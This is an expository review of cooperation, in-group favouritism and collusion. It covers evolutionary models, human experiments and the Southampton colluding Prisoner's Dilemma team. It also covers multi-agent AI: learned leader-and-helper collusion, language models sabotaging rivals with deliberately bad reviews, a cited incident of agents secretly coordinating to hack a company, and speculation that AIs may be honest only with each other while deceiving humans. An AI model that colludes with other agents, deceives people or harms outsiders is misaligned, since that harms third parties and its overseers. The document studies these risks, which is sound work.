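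Because offspring stay close to their parents, helpers soon live among other helpers. An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours of its own colour has a 20% chance of reproducing, while one that helps four free-riders has an 8% chance, which is below its chance of dying. Colour matters where clusters of different colours meet. Suppose a red ethnocentric agent has three red ethnocentric neighbours and one blue neighbour that helps everyone. The red agent receives help from all four and helps three, so its chance of reproducing is 21%. If the blue agent's other three neighbours are also blue and help everyone, it receives help from three and helps four, so its chance is 17%. Red offspring will therefore tend to fill the empty squares along the border.

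Agents use colour to recognise their own group, much as programs in a tournament can use agreed opening moves to identify their team-mates. But colour may explain less than the result suggests. In *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, Jansson (2013) argues that the model tells us little about ethnocentrism because an agent's neighbours are mostly its clones. An agent that helps its own colour is then mainly helping close relatives. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) removed the colour groups from the model and found that even more cooperation evolved. He also found that the results are sensitive to the assumptions about geography.

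Bausch's result is the more damaging one because it shows that the agents did not need favouritism to cooperate. Cooperation seems to come from living beside relatives, and colour lets agents withhold it from others. Still, a preference for one's own kind can spread in the model without any reward for defeating outsiders. The preference is also milder than in Choi and Bowles's model. An ethnocentric agent refuses to help agents of other colours but never attacks them, so it harms them only by taking up space that their offspring could have used.

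### Was ancestral war deadly enough?

Choi and Bowles presented their model as a possible history of human nature, which requires early humans to have fought often. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, collected evidence from 15 archaeological entries and eight ethnographic studies. He defined war as any event in which a coalition from one group tried to injure members of another, which includes ambushes and revenge killings. War caused about 14% of deaths on average, ranging from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia. A second site near the Nubian one had only 3%.

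Bowles then used the Price equation to calculate the largest individual cost, c*, at which altruism could still spread through war:

**c\* = 2kλ[F/(1 − F) + 1/n]**

Here k is the chance per generation that a group enters a contest in which the loser disappears, and λ measures how strongly a larger share of altruists raises the chance of winning. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the group size. Altruism can evolve despite a greater loss of fitness to the altruist when contests are frequent, when altruists make a large difference to the outcome, or when groups differ genetically. Bowles estimated k as twice the share of deaths due to war, since groups on average lose half their contests.

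He applied the formula to three hunter-gatherer peoples in Arnhem Land, Australia. War caused about 21% of deaths among the Murngin, 10% among the Tiwi and 4.5% among the Anbara, which gives maximum costs of 0.133, 0.064 and 0.029. Even the lowest is substantial, because without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would cut the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations.

*The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (2011) presents an analytical model that agrees qualitatively with this condition. The condition's inputs are less certain than its algebra. Bowles had no way to measure λ for hunter-gatherers and set it at 2. If the true value is 1, every maximum cost halves. He also noted that skeletal evidence could lead to overestimates of violence, because researchers may be more likely to study and publish burials that show it, or to underestimates, because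 many wounds leave no trace on bone. Army surgeons in the wars between the United States and Native Americans found that fewer than a third of arrows struck bone.

Anthropologists still disagree about how old war is. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, describes one side that sees war as ancient and probably a force in human evolution, and another that sees it as a recent development. Both sides draw on the behaviour of other animals and of recent hunter-gatherers. Glowacki argues that our ancestors both fought other groups and cooperated with them. War also may not require altruism. In a 2017 paper, *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, wars arise when individuals each maximise their own fitness, and the results fit the broad patterns in ethnography and archaeology.

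Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible, because critics have rejected many of the assumptions that tied the model to prehistory. Böhm and colleagues think a cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, is still worth testing. Bowles had argued that the mechanism should be stronger for culture, because groups differ more in their customs than in their genes.

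### Hostility to outsiders, or preference for insiders?

A person who gives more to insiders than to outsiders may want to hurt the outsiders, or may just care more about the insiders. To tell which, experimenters need a third condition in which the partner's group is unknown. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. People cooperated more with their own group than with another group by about 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The difference was 0.19 when one person divided money and 0.42 when the payoffs depended on what both people did. The results fit a preference for insiders better than hostility to outsiders.

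Some experiments do find worse treatment of outsiders. Choi and Bowles cited one in Papua New Guinea, in which people punished ungenerosity towards a member of their own language group more severely when the offender came from another group. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, let people choose freely between helping, harming and doing both. Some chose acts that left everyone worse off, including themselves, and this aggression helped to sustain cooperation inside the group.

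Imagawa and colleagues (2026) assigned 287 people in Japan to groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings. Participants could take a safe 100 yen or try for 200, which they received only if their partner made the same choice. The share who took the risk was 78% when the partner was from their own group, 71% when the partner's group was unknown, and 66% when the partner was from the other group. The drop from 71% to 66% went along with lower expectations that outsiders would cooperate, not with less concern for their welfare, so it may not reflect hostility. The researchers had not predicted the drop and think it may be due to chance.

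Böhm and colleagues tested the theory's assumptions directly, in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how people divided money between an insider and an outsider, where self-interest could not affect the choice. Among 193 supporters of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, both traits independently predicted who would pay to help their own side and harm the other. The same was true of 425 Democrats and Republicans, but there the two traits and the control variables explained only 4% of the variation in harmful choices.

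The traits combine in ways that fit the 2007 model badly. In the German and American samples, the more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements, the largest category, combined altruism with equal regard for insiders and outsiders. This category most resembles the model's tolerant altruists, who are rare in both of its lasting states. However, the model predicts parochial altruists mainly where conflict is frequent, and the participants were students, football fans and online volunteers rather than people at war.

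Böhm and colleagues therefore also studied the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who regularly fight their neighbours. Near the border, 54% of participants had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16% in the interior. People near the border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom, as the model predicts, but no more parochial. Nearly everyone in both areas favoured their own group, and 100 of the 111 participants were classed as weakly parochial. Kibris, Pickard and Uler, in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, did find an effect on parochialism. In their natural experiment, people exposed to armed conflict gave less to out-group recipients than people who were not exposed, mainly because of war trauma.

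Hostility also depends on who the outsiders are. In the last of the five studies, 236 Americans were slightly more parochial when they divided money between groups they saw as in sharper conflict, but their altruism towards insiders did not change. Choi and Bowles's model cannot represent this, because it gives each person a single attitude to all outsiders.

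## Programs that helped one team-mate win a tournament

In 2004, a team at the University of Southampton entered a tournament with programs that recognised each other by their opening moves, much as the agents in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation of ethnocentrism recognised their own kind by colour. Most of the programs then gave up their own chance of winning so that a team-mate could come first. The team designed this behaviour, but in later experiments, machine learning and simulated evolution produced much of it without anyone programming it in.

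### The anniversary tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma famous in the early 1980s with two computer tournaments. In this game, two programs play many rounds against each other and can react to earlier moves. In each round, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. In the tournaments, every program played every other, and the one with the most points won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

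Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised a rerun for the twentieth anniversary. Researchers could now enter several programs each, and one version of the tournament added noise, a small chance that a move would come out wrong.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how the Southampton programs worked. Each one began every game with a fixed sequence of moves, its code word, and compared the opponent's opening moves with the team's code words. What it did next depended on whom it had met:

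- When a helper met its team's leader, the helper cooperated in every round and the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points per round and the helper got none.
- When two helpers met, both cooperated.
- When a helper met an outsider, the helper defected for the rest of the game.
- When the leader met an outsider, it played a standard strategy such as tit-for-tat.

Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, a total of 112, which was just over half of the 223 entries. A news report at the time, Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), gave the number as 60, but *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by two rival entrants, Slany and Kienreich, also gave 112.

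In the version without noise, Southampton took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best two programs from outside the team scored 100,611 and 100,604. Many of the helpers finished at the bottom. Southampton also won the noisy version, where Rogers and colleagues report that the winner beat the next competitor by 13%. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that the team had entered far too many programs and would have won with about 20.

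The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly praised a solution that lets agents "collude, rather than compete". Kendall said that the rules allowed collusion and that preventing it between entrants would be impossible. Some people asked whether it was cheating. Slany and Kienreich thought it wasn't, because the organisers had invited cooperating strategies. But they had a stake in the question, having submitted a leader with more than 10,000 helpers, of which the organisers admitted one. They had also entered colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently didn't notice.

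By the definition used so far, the Southampton programs colluded against the other entrants, but they did not defeat the organisers' intentions. For the 2005 competition, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a league for single entries. Many more researchers entered teams despite the limit, and members of three different teams took three of the top four places in the main league without noise.

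### A winner in a poorer tournament

*Tit for Tat*, an October 2004 blog post from Princeton CITP, argued that Southampton's strategy had not really beaten tit-for-tat. The average Southampton program apparently scored lower than tit-for-tat, so the scheme made sense only because the tournament rewarded the single highest score.

In a small example, one leader and nine helpers play ten outsiders, which all use tit-for-tat. Each game lasts 200 rounds, and the opening moves are left out for simplicity.

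| Program | Points against the leader | Points against helpers | Points against outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 9 × 1,000 | 10 × 600 | 15,000 |
| Each helper | 0 | 8 × 600 | 10 × 200 | 6,800 |
| Each outsider | 600 | 9 × 200 | 9 × 600 | 7,800 |

The leader wins with almost twice an outsider's score, but the team's mean of 7,620 is lower than the outsiders' 7,800. If all twenty programs had played tit-for-tat, each would have scored 11,400. The scheme therefore helps a team if the organiser judges it by its best member rather than by its mean.

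Half of the leader's advantage comes from the helpers' sacrifice and half from their hostility to outsiders. If the helpers let the leader exploit them but played tit-for-tat with outsiders, the leader would still score 15,000, but each outsider would score 11,400, so the lead would shrink from 7,200 points to 3,600. Defecting against an outsider lowers both the helper's and the outsider's scores by 400 points. The leader's score doesn't change, but its lead over the outsider grows.

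Judging teams by their mean does not always remove the incentive to attack outsiders. If a tenth helper replaces one outsider, the team's mean rises to 7,945 and the outsiders' falls to 7,400. Both groups suffer the same total damage, but the team is larger and so loses less per member. An organiser comparing the two groups within this tournament would now prefer the colluding team, although its members do much worse than twenty tit-for-tat players would.

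Noise, meaning accidental moves, also changes the result. Between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. Team-mates that recognise each other can ignore such accidents. Rogers and colleagues simulated a leader and four helpers against 18 other programs, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, each helper about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. The helpers lost points to the leader but gained more by cooperating reliably with each other. Teams of three, four or five had a higher mean score than every outsider, but teams of two did not. The objection in the Princeton CITP post therefore holds without noise but not always with it.

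Low-scoring helpers tend to disappear when programs multiply according to their own scores. Other researchers had found that eliminating weak programs between rounds made teams moderately less successful in games without noise. Rogers and colleagues tried a similar process with noise, repeatedly drawing two programs at random and copying the higher-scoring one into the next generation. Teams of five still won 94% of these contests, compared with 96% of ordinary tournaments.

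### The same roles without a programmer

Programs can also learn to divide into leaders and helpers under winner-take-all scoring. Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, used reinforcement learning to train two programs in a tournament against five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. The highest scorer won all the points that the players had earned. The two learners shared the points if either won, but they could not exchange messages or see who their opponent was.

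Each learner estimated the reward that each move would eventually bring in each situation, and updated its estimates after play. The two took turns learning, each for 300 tournaments while the other stayed almost fixed. Because they could learn how long a game lasted, they might have won simply by defecting in the last round. Goodman therefore gave them a handicap of 3 points per opponent.

When games lasted more than five rounds, the learners reliably found ways to win together. One mostly defected and became the winner. The other, its helper, cooperated with it even while being exploited, and defected against outsiders often enough to stop them from winning. All the winning pairs used the first two moves to identify their roles. The eventual winner defected first and then cooperated, while the helper began by cooperating.

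The opening moves that served as signals also affected how the fixed strategies responded, so the same moves tended to work in every run. Goodman combined learners from 20 independent runs, and 85% of the runs yielded at least one leader-and-helper pair that won. Agents trained separately may therefore still recognise each other if they learned in the same environment.

The experiment was small, with short games and only five fixed opponents, and the learners tried more than 90% of the possible situations. The results show that a shared prize for the best member can be enough to produce the behaviour, but they do not isolate the effect of winner-take-all scoring, because Goodman did not train a comparison pair on the team's mean score.

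Simulated evolution has also produced recognition signals. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) used a population of fixed size. At each step, they copied one program, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and removed another at random, until only one kind remained. They then evolved three small programs for their ability to take over a population when they started as half of it.

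Two of the three programs developed a handshake that nobody had programmed. One opened by cooperating twice and then defecting, the other by cooperating once and then defecting. Each cooperated with opponents that gave the right handshake and defected against almost all others. The third evolved in games with 1% noise, had no handshake and cooperated much more widely.

Among the 164 strategies that Knight and colleagues compared, those with handshakes were best at keeping newcomers out. The strategies best at invading other populations had evolved to earn as many points as possible, and they cooperated with many different opponents. Scoring programs on how well they took over a population, rather than on points, may therefore have made them cooperate with fewer kinds of opponents, although three evolved programs are too few to be sure.

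### What different scores reward

The tournament example can be used to compare four ways of scoring agents during training.

| What the score measures | What it rewards | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own points | Help that the recipient repays | A helper loses 600 points by serving the leader, so training discourages it |
| The team's total or mean | Acts that gain the team more than they cost it | Serving the leader earns the pair 1,000 points instead of 1,200, so training discourages it |
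| The team's mean relative to its rivals' | Raising the team's score or lowering the rivals' | Attacking outsiders pays once the team outnumbers them |
| The team's best member | Moving points to one agent | The leader gains 400 points from each helper's sacrifice, so training encourages it |

Individual scores discourage this kind of sacrifice, but they can discourage useful help as well. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams to the problem. An agent that pays the whole cost of helping but receives only a share of the benefit will help if

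**share × benefit to the team > cost to the agent**

Checking a colleague's plan might use up 1 unit of an agent's reward and save the team 3. If agents care only about their own reward, one that receives half the benefit will do the check because it gets 1.5 back, but one that receives a quarter won't because it gets only 0.75. In the paper's experiment, an agent could pay to uncover a hazard in another agent's case and post an anonymous warning. Two advanced models, Muse and Opus, completed the whole process at the highest possible rate.

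A shared score gives every member the full benefit, but it can reward members that do nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that a nearly silent agent gets the same credit as its busy team-mates. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in both older systems and teams of language models.

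The evidence on how well shared scores work is mixed. In *LangMARL* (2026), performance fell in two cooperative games when a single team reward replaced separate credit for each agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on the same collective score and lets roles and hierarchy develop during training. It cites earlier work in the video game StarCraft in which agents trained only on the team's reward did as well as those trained with more elaborate methods of assigning credit.

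Relative scores give agents a reason to hold others back. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), competing language models sometimes gave opponents deliberately bad reviews to protect themselves. A fair judge reduced the excessive competition, but increasing the group from 4 agents to 10 made little difference.

Rewarding the best member produces self-sacrifice only if credit for the win reaches whatever controls the helpers. For example, one model could play all ten roles in the Southampton-style team and be trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely when its score is above a baseline, here the team's mean of 7,620 points. If the trainer scores each helper's moves with that helper's own 6,800 points, the model learns to stop serving the leader. It learns both to lead and to serve if the trainer scores every member's moves with the leader's 15,000 points.

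When each agent has its own weights, the reward has to reach the helper's weights in some other way. Goodman did this by sharing the prize. The same requirement applies when a developer copies winning programs instead of training them. Southampton's leaders and helpers followed different instructions, so copying only a winning leader would have produced more leaders and no helpers. If one program could play either role, copying the winner would also copy the willingness to help. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness would then be high because the agent receiving help also carries the trait for giving it.

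Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. This incident again raises the question of who gains from a helper's loss.

### Recognition signals and impostors

Southampton's code words worked like the green beards mentioned earlier. Impostors can exploit both by displaying the label and accepting help without giving any. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that selection favours these impostors, which is why biologists expect green beards to be rare unless the label and the helping are tightly linked.

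Social amoebae are a real example. These single-celled organisms gather when food runs out, and some die to help others survive as spores. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that cells with a broken copy of one recognition gene exploited their partners, but only if they still carried a matching signal. These cheats formed few spores when they developed without altruists, which probably limits their spread.

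The Southampton team had several defences against impostors. When a helper recognised another helper, it checked that the other kept cooperating, and began to defect if the other stopped. This check could not expose a rival posing as a leader, because real leaders were supposed to defect, so the team gave leaders a separate code word. A rival had little chance to learn the word because each pair of programs met only once. Slany and Kienreich made their leader and helpers repeat the handshake at changing intervals, with the leader announcing the next interval in code.

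A longer code word is harder to match by accident, but it takes more rounds and gives noise more chances to corrupt it. With two random code words of L moves, the chance of telling an outsider from a team-mate is 1 − 2/2ᴸ. If one move in ten goes wrong, the chance that both team-mates' code words arrive intact is 0.9²ᴸ. For three moves, these chances are 75% and 53%. Rogers and colleagues raised them to 94% and 89% with an error-correcting code, which spread a five-move code word over 15 moves and could repair up to three mistakes.

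Programs can also send a signal by accident. In the 2005 league for single entries, two of the weakest programs kept cooperating with the winner and with Slany and Kienreich's entry, even though both defected against them. This looked like a leader-and-helper scheme, but Slany and Kienreich deny any arrangement. They think their program's ordinary attempts to repair cooperation set off the weaker programs' response.

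Language models can respond to signals of similarity without having evolved or learned a handshake. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner before a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Eight of the nine almost always defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. Six of them cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached some level between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at the highest levels.

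Most of this cooperation seems to come from the superrational argument that a similar partner will probably make the same choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) distinguishes such cooperation from the green-beard effect, in which a gene spreads by helping copies of itself. But false signals can exploit both. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so an impostor might only need to claim convincingly that it is similar.

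### Honest with whom?

A team that depends on signals needs its members to signal truthfully, so training agents together might make them honest. The forum post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* suggests that competition between AI agents could instead produce deception and manipulation, because competition between humans may have driven the evolution of these traits.

One commenter replied that honesty had also evolved through interaction with other people, and was inclined to be optimistic. A second agreed that honesty can help a group, because members benefit from being able to make believable commitments. But the second saw reason for hope only among AI agents, and expected deception to do better than honesty when AI deals with humans. The first then asked whether AIs might evolve to be honest only with each other.

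The tournament supports the narrower hope that agents selected as a group will be honest with one another. Southampton's programs signalled truthfully to their team-mates because the scheme would have failed otherwise, but it did not require them to treat outsiders well. Training would discourage agents from lying to people, or harming outsiders in other ways, only if doing so lowered the agents' score.

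## Human groups: punishment, shared norms and bribery

People learn how to treat outsiders largely from the groups they belong to. A shop apprentice may learn never to short-change a stranger, while a recruit at a corrupt police station learns how to share out the bribes. Both are examples of cultural evolution, which is change in a population's behaviour through teaching and imitation rather than genes. Both norms can outlast the people who started them, because members who break them get into trouble with the others.

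### Why punishment can stabilise almost any norm

Punishing free-riders can keep a group cooperating, but it takes time and effort and risks revenge. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, which other members can exploit by cooperating but leaving the punishment to others. Those members do better than the punishers and tend to replace them, and free-riding then becomes advantageous again. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

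Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the problem in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions of the model. In one, punishers act only against free-riders, who then start to cooperate. If punishers never recover what they lose by punishing, both punishment and cooperation die out. If they gain enough from the free-riders' new contributions, the population settles into a mixture of punishers, cooperators who don't punish, and free-riders.

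In the other version, members also punish anyone who fails to punish. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that following a norm costs a member c per round, punishing a violation costs k, and being on the receiving end costs p. Violations are rare and occur in a share e of rounds. In a group where everyone else follows and enforces the norm, a member has three options:

| What the member does | Loss per round | Loss if c = 2, k = 1, p = 5 and e = 0.1 |
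|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm and punishes violators | c + ek | 2.1 |
| Follows the norm but never punishes | c + ep | 2.5 |
| Breaks the norm but punishes other violators | p + ek | 5.1 |

The norm is stable if

**p > c and p > k**

Neither condition depends on how the norm affects the group or whether it harms outsiders, because in a large group one member's choice hardly changes these effects. "Always cover for a colleague" is therefore as stable as "report any colleague who closes unfinished paperwork" if members punish disobedience to both equally hard.

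Stability does not explain how a norm begins. In a group of 20 where nobody else follows the norm, a lone enforcer would have to punish 19 violators and would lose 19 units per round. Historical accidents can therefore leave neighbouring groups with different norms, each hard to change from within.

Human groups sometimes punish people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran public-goods games in 16 societies and let players punish each other. Groups that cooperated well punished free-riders heavily. But in some societies, players also punished those who contributed most, and cooperation there stayed low.

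Krasnow and colleagues doubt that people punish non-punishers, and argue that cooperation can evolve even if they don't. In their simulations, agents punish only some of the time, belong to several overlapping groups, and cooperate in the presence of anyone who has punished them before. Being punished also harms an agent more than cooperating does. Punishment and cooperation both evolved easily through individual selection under these conditions, even in sizeable groups. This is a good answer to the second-order free-rider problem. However, agents could not punish cooperators, so the simulations did not test whether punishment would also sustain harmful norms.

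### Competition between groups

If many norms are stable, stability alone cannot determine which ones spread. According to the theory of cultural group selection, competition between groups does. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) calls the central step equilibrium selection, in which groups settle on different stable norms and the more cooperative groups then outcompete the others.

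A group's norms can spread when the group grows faster than its neighbours, when it conquers them, when it attracts migrants, or when members of less successful groups copy it. For example, German dye makers overtook their British rivals with the help of industrial research laboratories, which British and American firms later copied.

The Price equation shows how different the groups need to be. If F is the share of variation that lies between groups, cooperation spreads when

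**B/C > (1 − F)/F**

where B measures how steeply a group's average fitness rises with its share of cooperators, and C is how much less a cooperator earns than a free-rider in the same group. In the earlier example of eight agents with three cooperators in one group and one in the other, F was 0.25, so B/C had to exceed 3. It was only 2, and the cooperators' share fell.

Migration and intermarriage keep F low for genes, but F can stay higher for culture because newcomers can adopt local customs. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data and found that neighbouring populations differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes. A tenfold increase in F, from 0.01 to 0.1, lowers the required ratio from 99 to 9. Punishment lowers C, because free-riders no longer earn more than cooperators.

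Other evidence is consistent with the theory. Researchers estimated from how often groups in Papua New Guinea died out or broke up that a custom that benefits groups could spread through most of a region in 500 to 1,000 years. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) tested a prediction about individuals and found that people punished free-riders more when their group was competing with another, while competition did not affect how much they punished cooperators.

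The norms that win such competitions may still allow people to harm outsiders. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. Peers punish men who show cowardice. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd asked Turkana raiders to judge different kinds of raid. The raiders thought highly of men who took animals from another ethnic group and badly of men who raided another Turkana territory, although the raiders' own territory would have shared the spoils in both cases. Raids between ethnic groups cause about half of deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana causes only 1%.

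The Turkana have norms that protect people far beyond the family or village, and they also use those norms to organise attacks on everyone outside that circle. This resembles the parochial altruism in Choi and Bowles's simulations, except that the Turkana fight largely because of shared rules and the threat of punishment, rather than an inherited willingness to fight.

Smith doubts that cultural group selection explains as much as its supporters think. Groups do compete, but people judge their group's norms and reshape them to suit themselves where they can, rather than simply absorbing them and punishing whoever breaks them. Since an individual often does well when the group does well, self-interested people may design rules that benefit the group without any earlier selection among groups. Supporters of cultural group selection concede that nobody has accurately measured its strength.

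This disagreement matters more for explaining the history of human cooperation than for predicting how groups treat outsiders. Competition between groups doesn't favor rules that limit outsiders' losses, and members who design their own rules have no reason to consider those losses either, unless the losses come back to hurt them.

### Two people who profit from the same lie

Collusion between people can arise in a single session, without generations of cultural evolution. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) produced it by giving pairs of strangers a shared reason to lie.

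Player A rolled a die in private and reported the result on a computer. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that result. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that number in euros; otherwise neither received anything. Each of the 20 pairs in this condition played 20 rounds. Other participants played with different payments, or took both roles themselves.

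| How the experimenters paid the players | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7% |
| A and B both receive the matching number | 81.5% |
| One person plays both roles | 55% |
| A receives the matching number, B receives €1 for any match | 61% |
| A receives the matching number, B always receives €1 | 41.5% |

Pairs with equal payoffs reported matches almost five times as often as honest players would. These pairs cost the experimenters an average of €8.56 per round, compared with €1.16 for an honest pair. The money came from outside the pair, from the research budget, and participants might have lied less if they had been taking it from a person in the next room.

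Many people seem to have lied partly for their partner's benefit, so they were cooperating as well as cheating. B players who received €1 whatever happened had nothing to gain from a match, yet they still reported more than twice as many as honest reporting would produce. In another condition, A received the fixed payment and B kept the full incentive to lie. Matches fell by about as much as when B had the fixed payment, even though B decided whether to report a match.

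The players could not discuss a plan, but their reports could serve as signals. In the equal-payoff condition, five A players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match in all 20 rounds. Only five of the other 15 B players reported a match every time. In one pair, both players reported fours for the first five rounds. A then reported another four, but B reported a six, so neither was paid for that round. Weisel and Shalvi think B was probably suggesting a move to higher numbers.

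Another experiment with 236 people in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and doubling the payments made no clear difference. Adding £2 to every payment, whether or not the numbers matched, seemed to reduce lying among pairs with equal payoffs, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

Nobody selected the pairs for lying, so the experiment shows only that people will readily collude when joint rewards make it profitable. Selection could make lying more common, because the equal-payoff players earned an average of €4.28 each per round, while honest players would have earned €0.58. An employer who promoted the best-paid pairs, or told new staff to imitate them, would spread the lying through the organisation.

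### An enforcer who takes bribes

Appointing one person to punish solves the second-order free-rider problem, because the other members no longer have to volunteer to do it, but it also gives them somebody to bribe. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption as small-scale cooperation that undermines larger-scale cooperation. A leader who gives a contract to his daughter is cooperating with his family at the expense of the state, and a bribe is a favour between two people that harms others.

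In an experiment published in 2017, Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich tested this idea on 274 people in Canada, who played in groups of four to seven. Each player received 10 points per round and could keep them or contribute to a shared pool. The computer picked a new leader at random in each round, and the leader could spend tax money on punishing other players. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader then accepted the offer, punished the player, or did neither.

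The researchers varied how much the pool returned and how strong the leader was. In the poor setting, each point contributed to the pool returned 0.3 points to every member, and in the rich setting it returned 0.6. A weak leader could remove one point from a player for each tax point spent, and a strong leader could remove three.

In a group of six, a point contributed in the poor setting creates 1.8 points in total, of which the leader receives 0.3. If the player pays that point as a bribe instead, the leader receives all of it and the others get nothing. In the rich setting, switching to a bribe loses the group 3.6 points instead of 1.8, but the leader still gains. A selfish leader therefore prefers bribes in both settings, and a strong one is better able to punish players who don't pay.

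Bribery reduced average contributions by 25%. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak leaders. In the poor setting, strong leaders raised contributions when bribery was not possible but lowered them when it was.

The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had contributed to the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw every player's contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader had responded to each. The table gives the changes in contributions, in standard deviations.

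| Setting | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Poor, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Rich, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Rich, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency recovered most of the loss in poor settings with a strong leader, and more than half of it in rich settings, whether the leader was strong or weak. In poor settings with a weak leader, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made the outcome slightly worse.

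Transparency shows people what others are doing, which helps only if others are behaving well or people already disapprove of bribery. In a poor group with a weak leader, players learned that hardly anyone contributed and that they would face little punishment if they didn't either. Muthukrishna remarks that people in this situation learn from transparency how much to pay rather than whether to pay. The researchers suspect that the richer groups with strong leaders had several stable outcomes, so information could help them move to a better one, while the poor groups with weak leaders had only one.

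The odds of a leader accepting a bribe also rose by about a fifth for each standard deviation increase in players' exposure to countries with a reputation for corruption. The odds fell by about a third for each standard deviation increase in corruption in the countries of players' ancestors, perhaps because children of immigrants were resisting a stereotype. These patterns come from a single Canadian sample, and the researchers urge great caution in applying any of the results outside the laboratory.

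### When norms protect outsiders

A group can govern itself well and still treat outsiders badly. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them, and identified eight principles behind their success. In 2013, David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox argued that these principles apply to almost any group whose members have to work together.

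Six of the principles concern the group's internal affairs. Successful groups have clear boundaries, divide burdens and benefits fairly, and let members take part in making the rules. They also monitor behaviour, begin with mild punishments and increase them for repeat offenders, and settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The seventh principle is that higher authorities respect the group's right to govern itself. The eighth is that groups within a larger system coordinate with each other at the appropriate scale.

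The first seven principles would help a cartel as much as a fishing village. A cartel's members need to know who belongs, share the profits in a way they accept, detect secret discounts and punish them without starting a price war, and they would benefit if the authorities didn't interfere. Farmers along an irrigation canal could likewise govern themselves well while leaving the next village without water. Only the eighth principle gives that village any protection, and only if the village has a say in how the groups coordinate.

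In 2010, Henrich and colleagues published the results of three experimental games played in 15 societies, ranging from foragers to wage-earners. In the first game, a player divided money with an anonymous partner, who had to accept the division. In the second, the partner could refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the third, an observer could pay to punish an unfair division. People shared more equally in societies that bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Members of world religions also made fairer offers, though not on every measure.

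These results fit the idea that people learn to deal fairly with strangers by trading in markets, but they do not prove it, because people who were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade. The partners were also anonymous members of the same community, so the games are a better test of fairness without personal ties than of fairness to another group.

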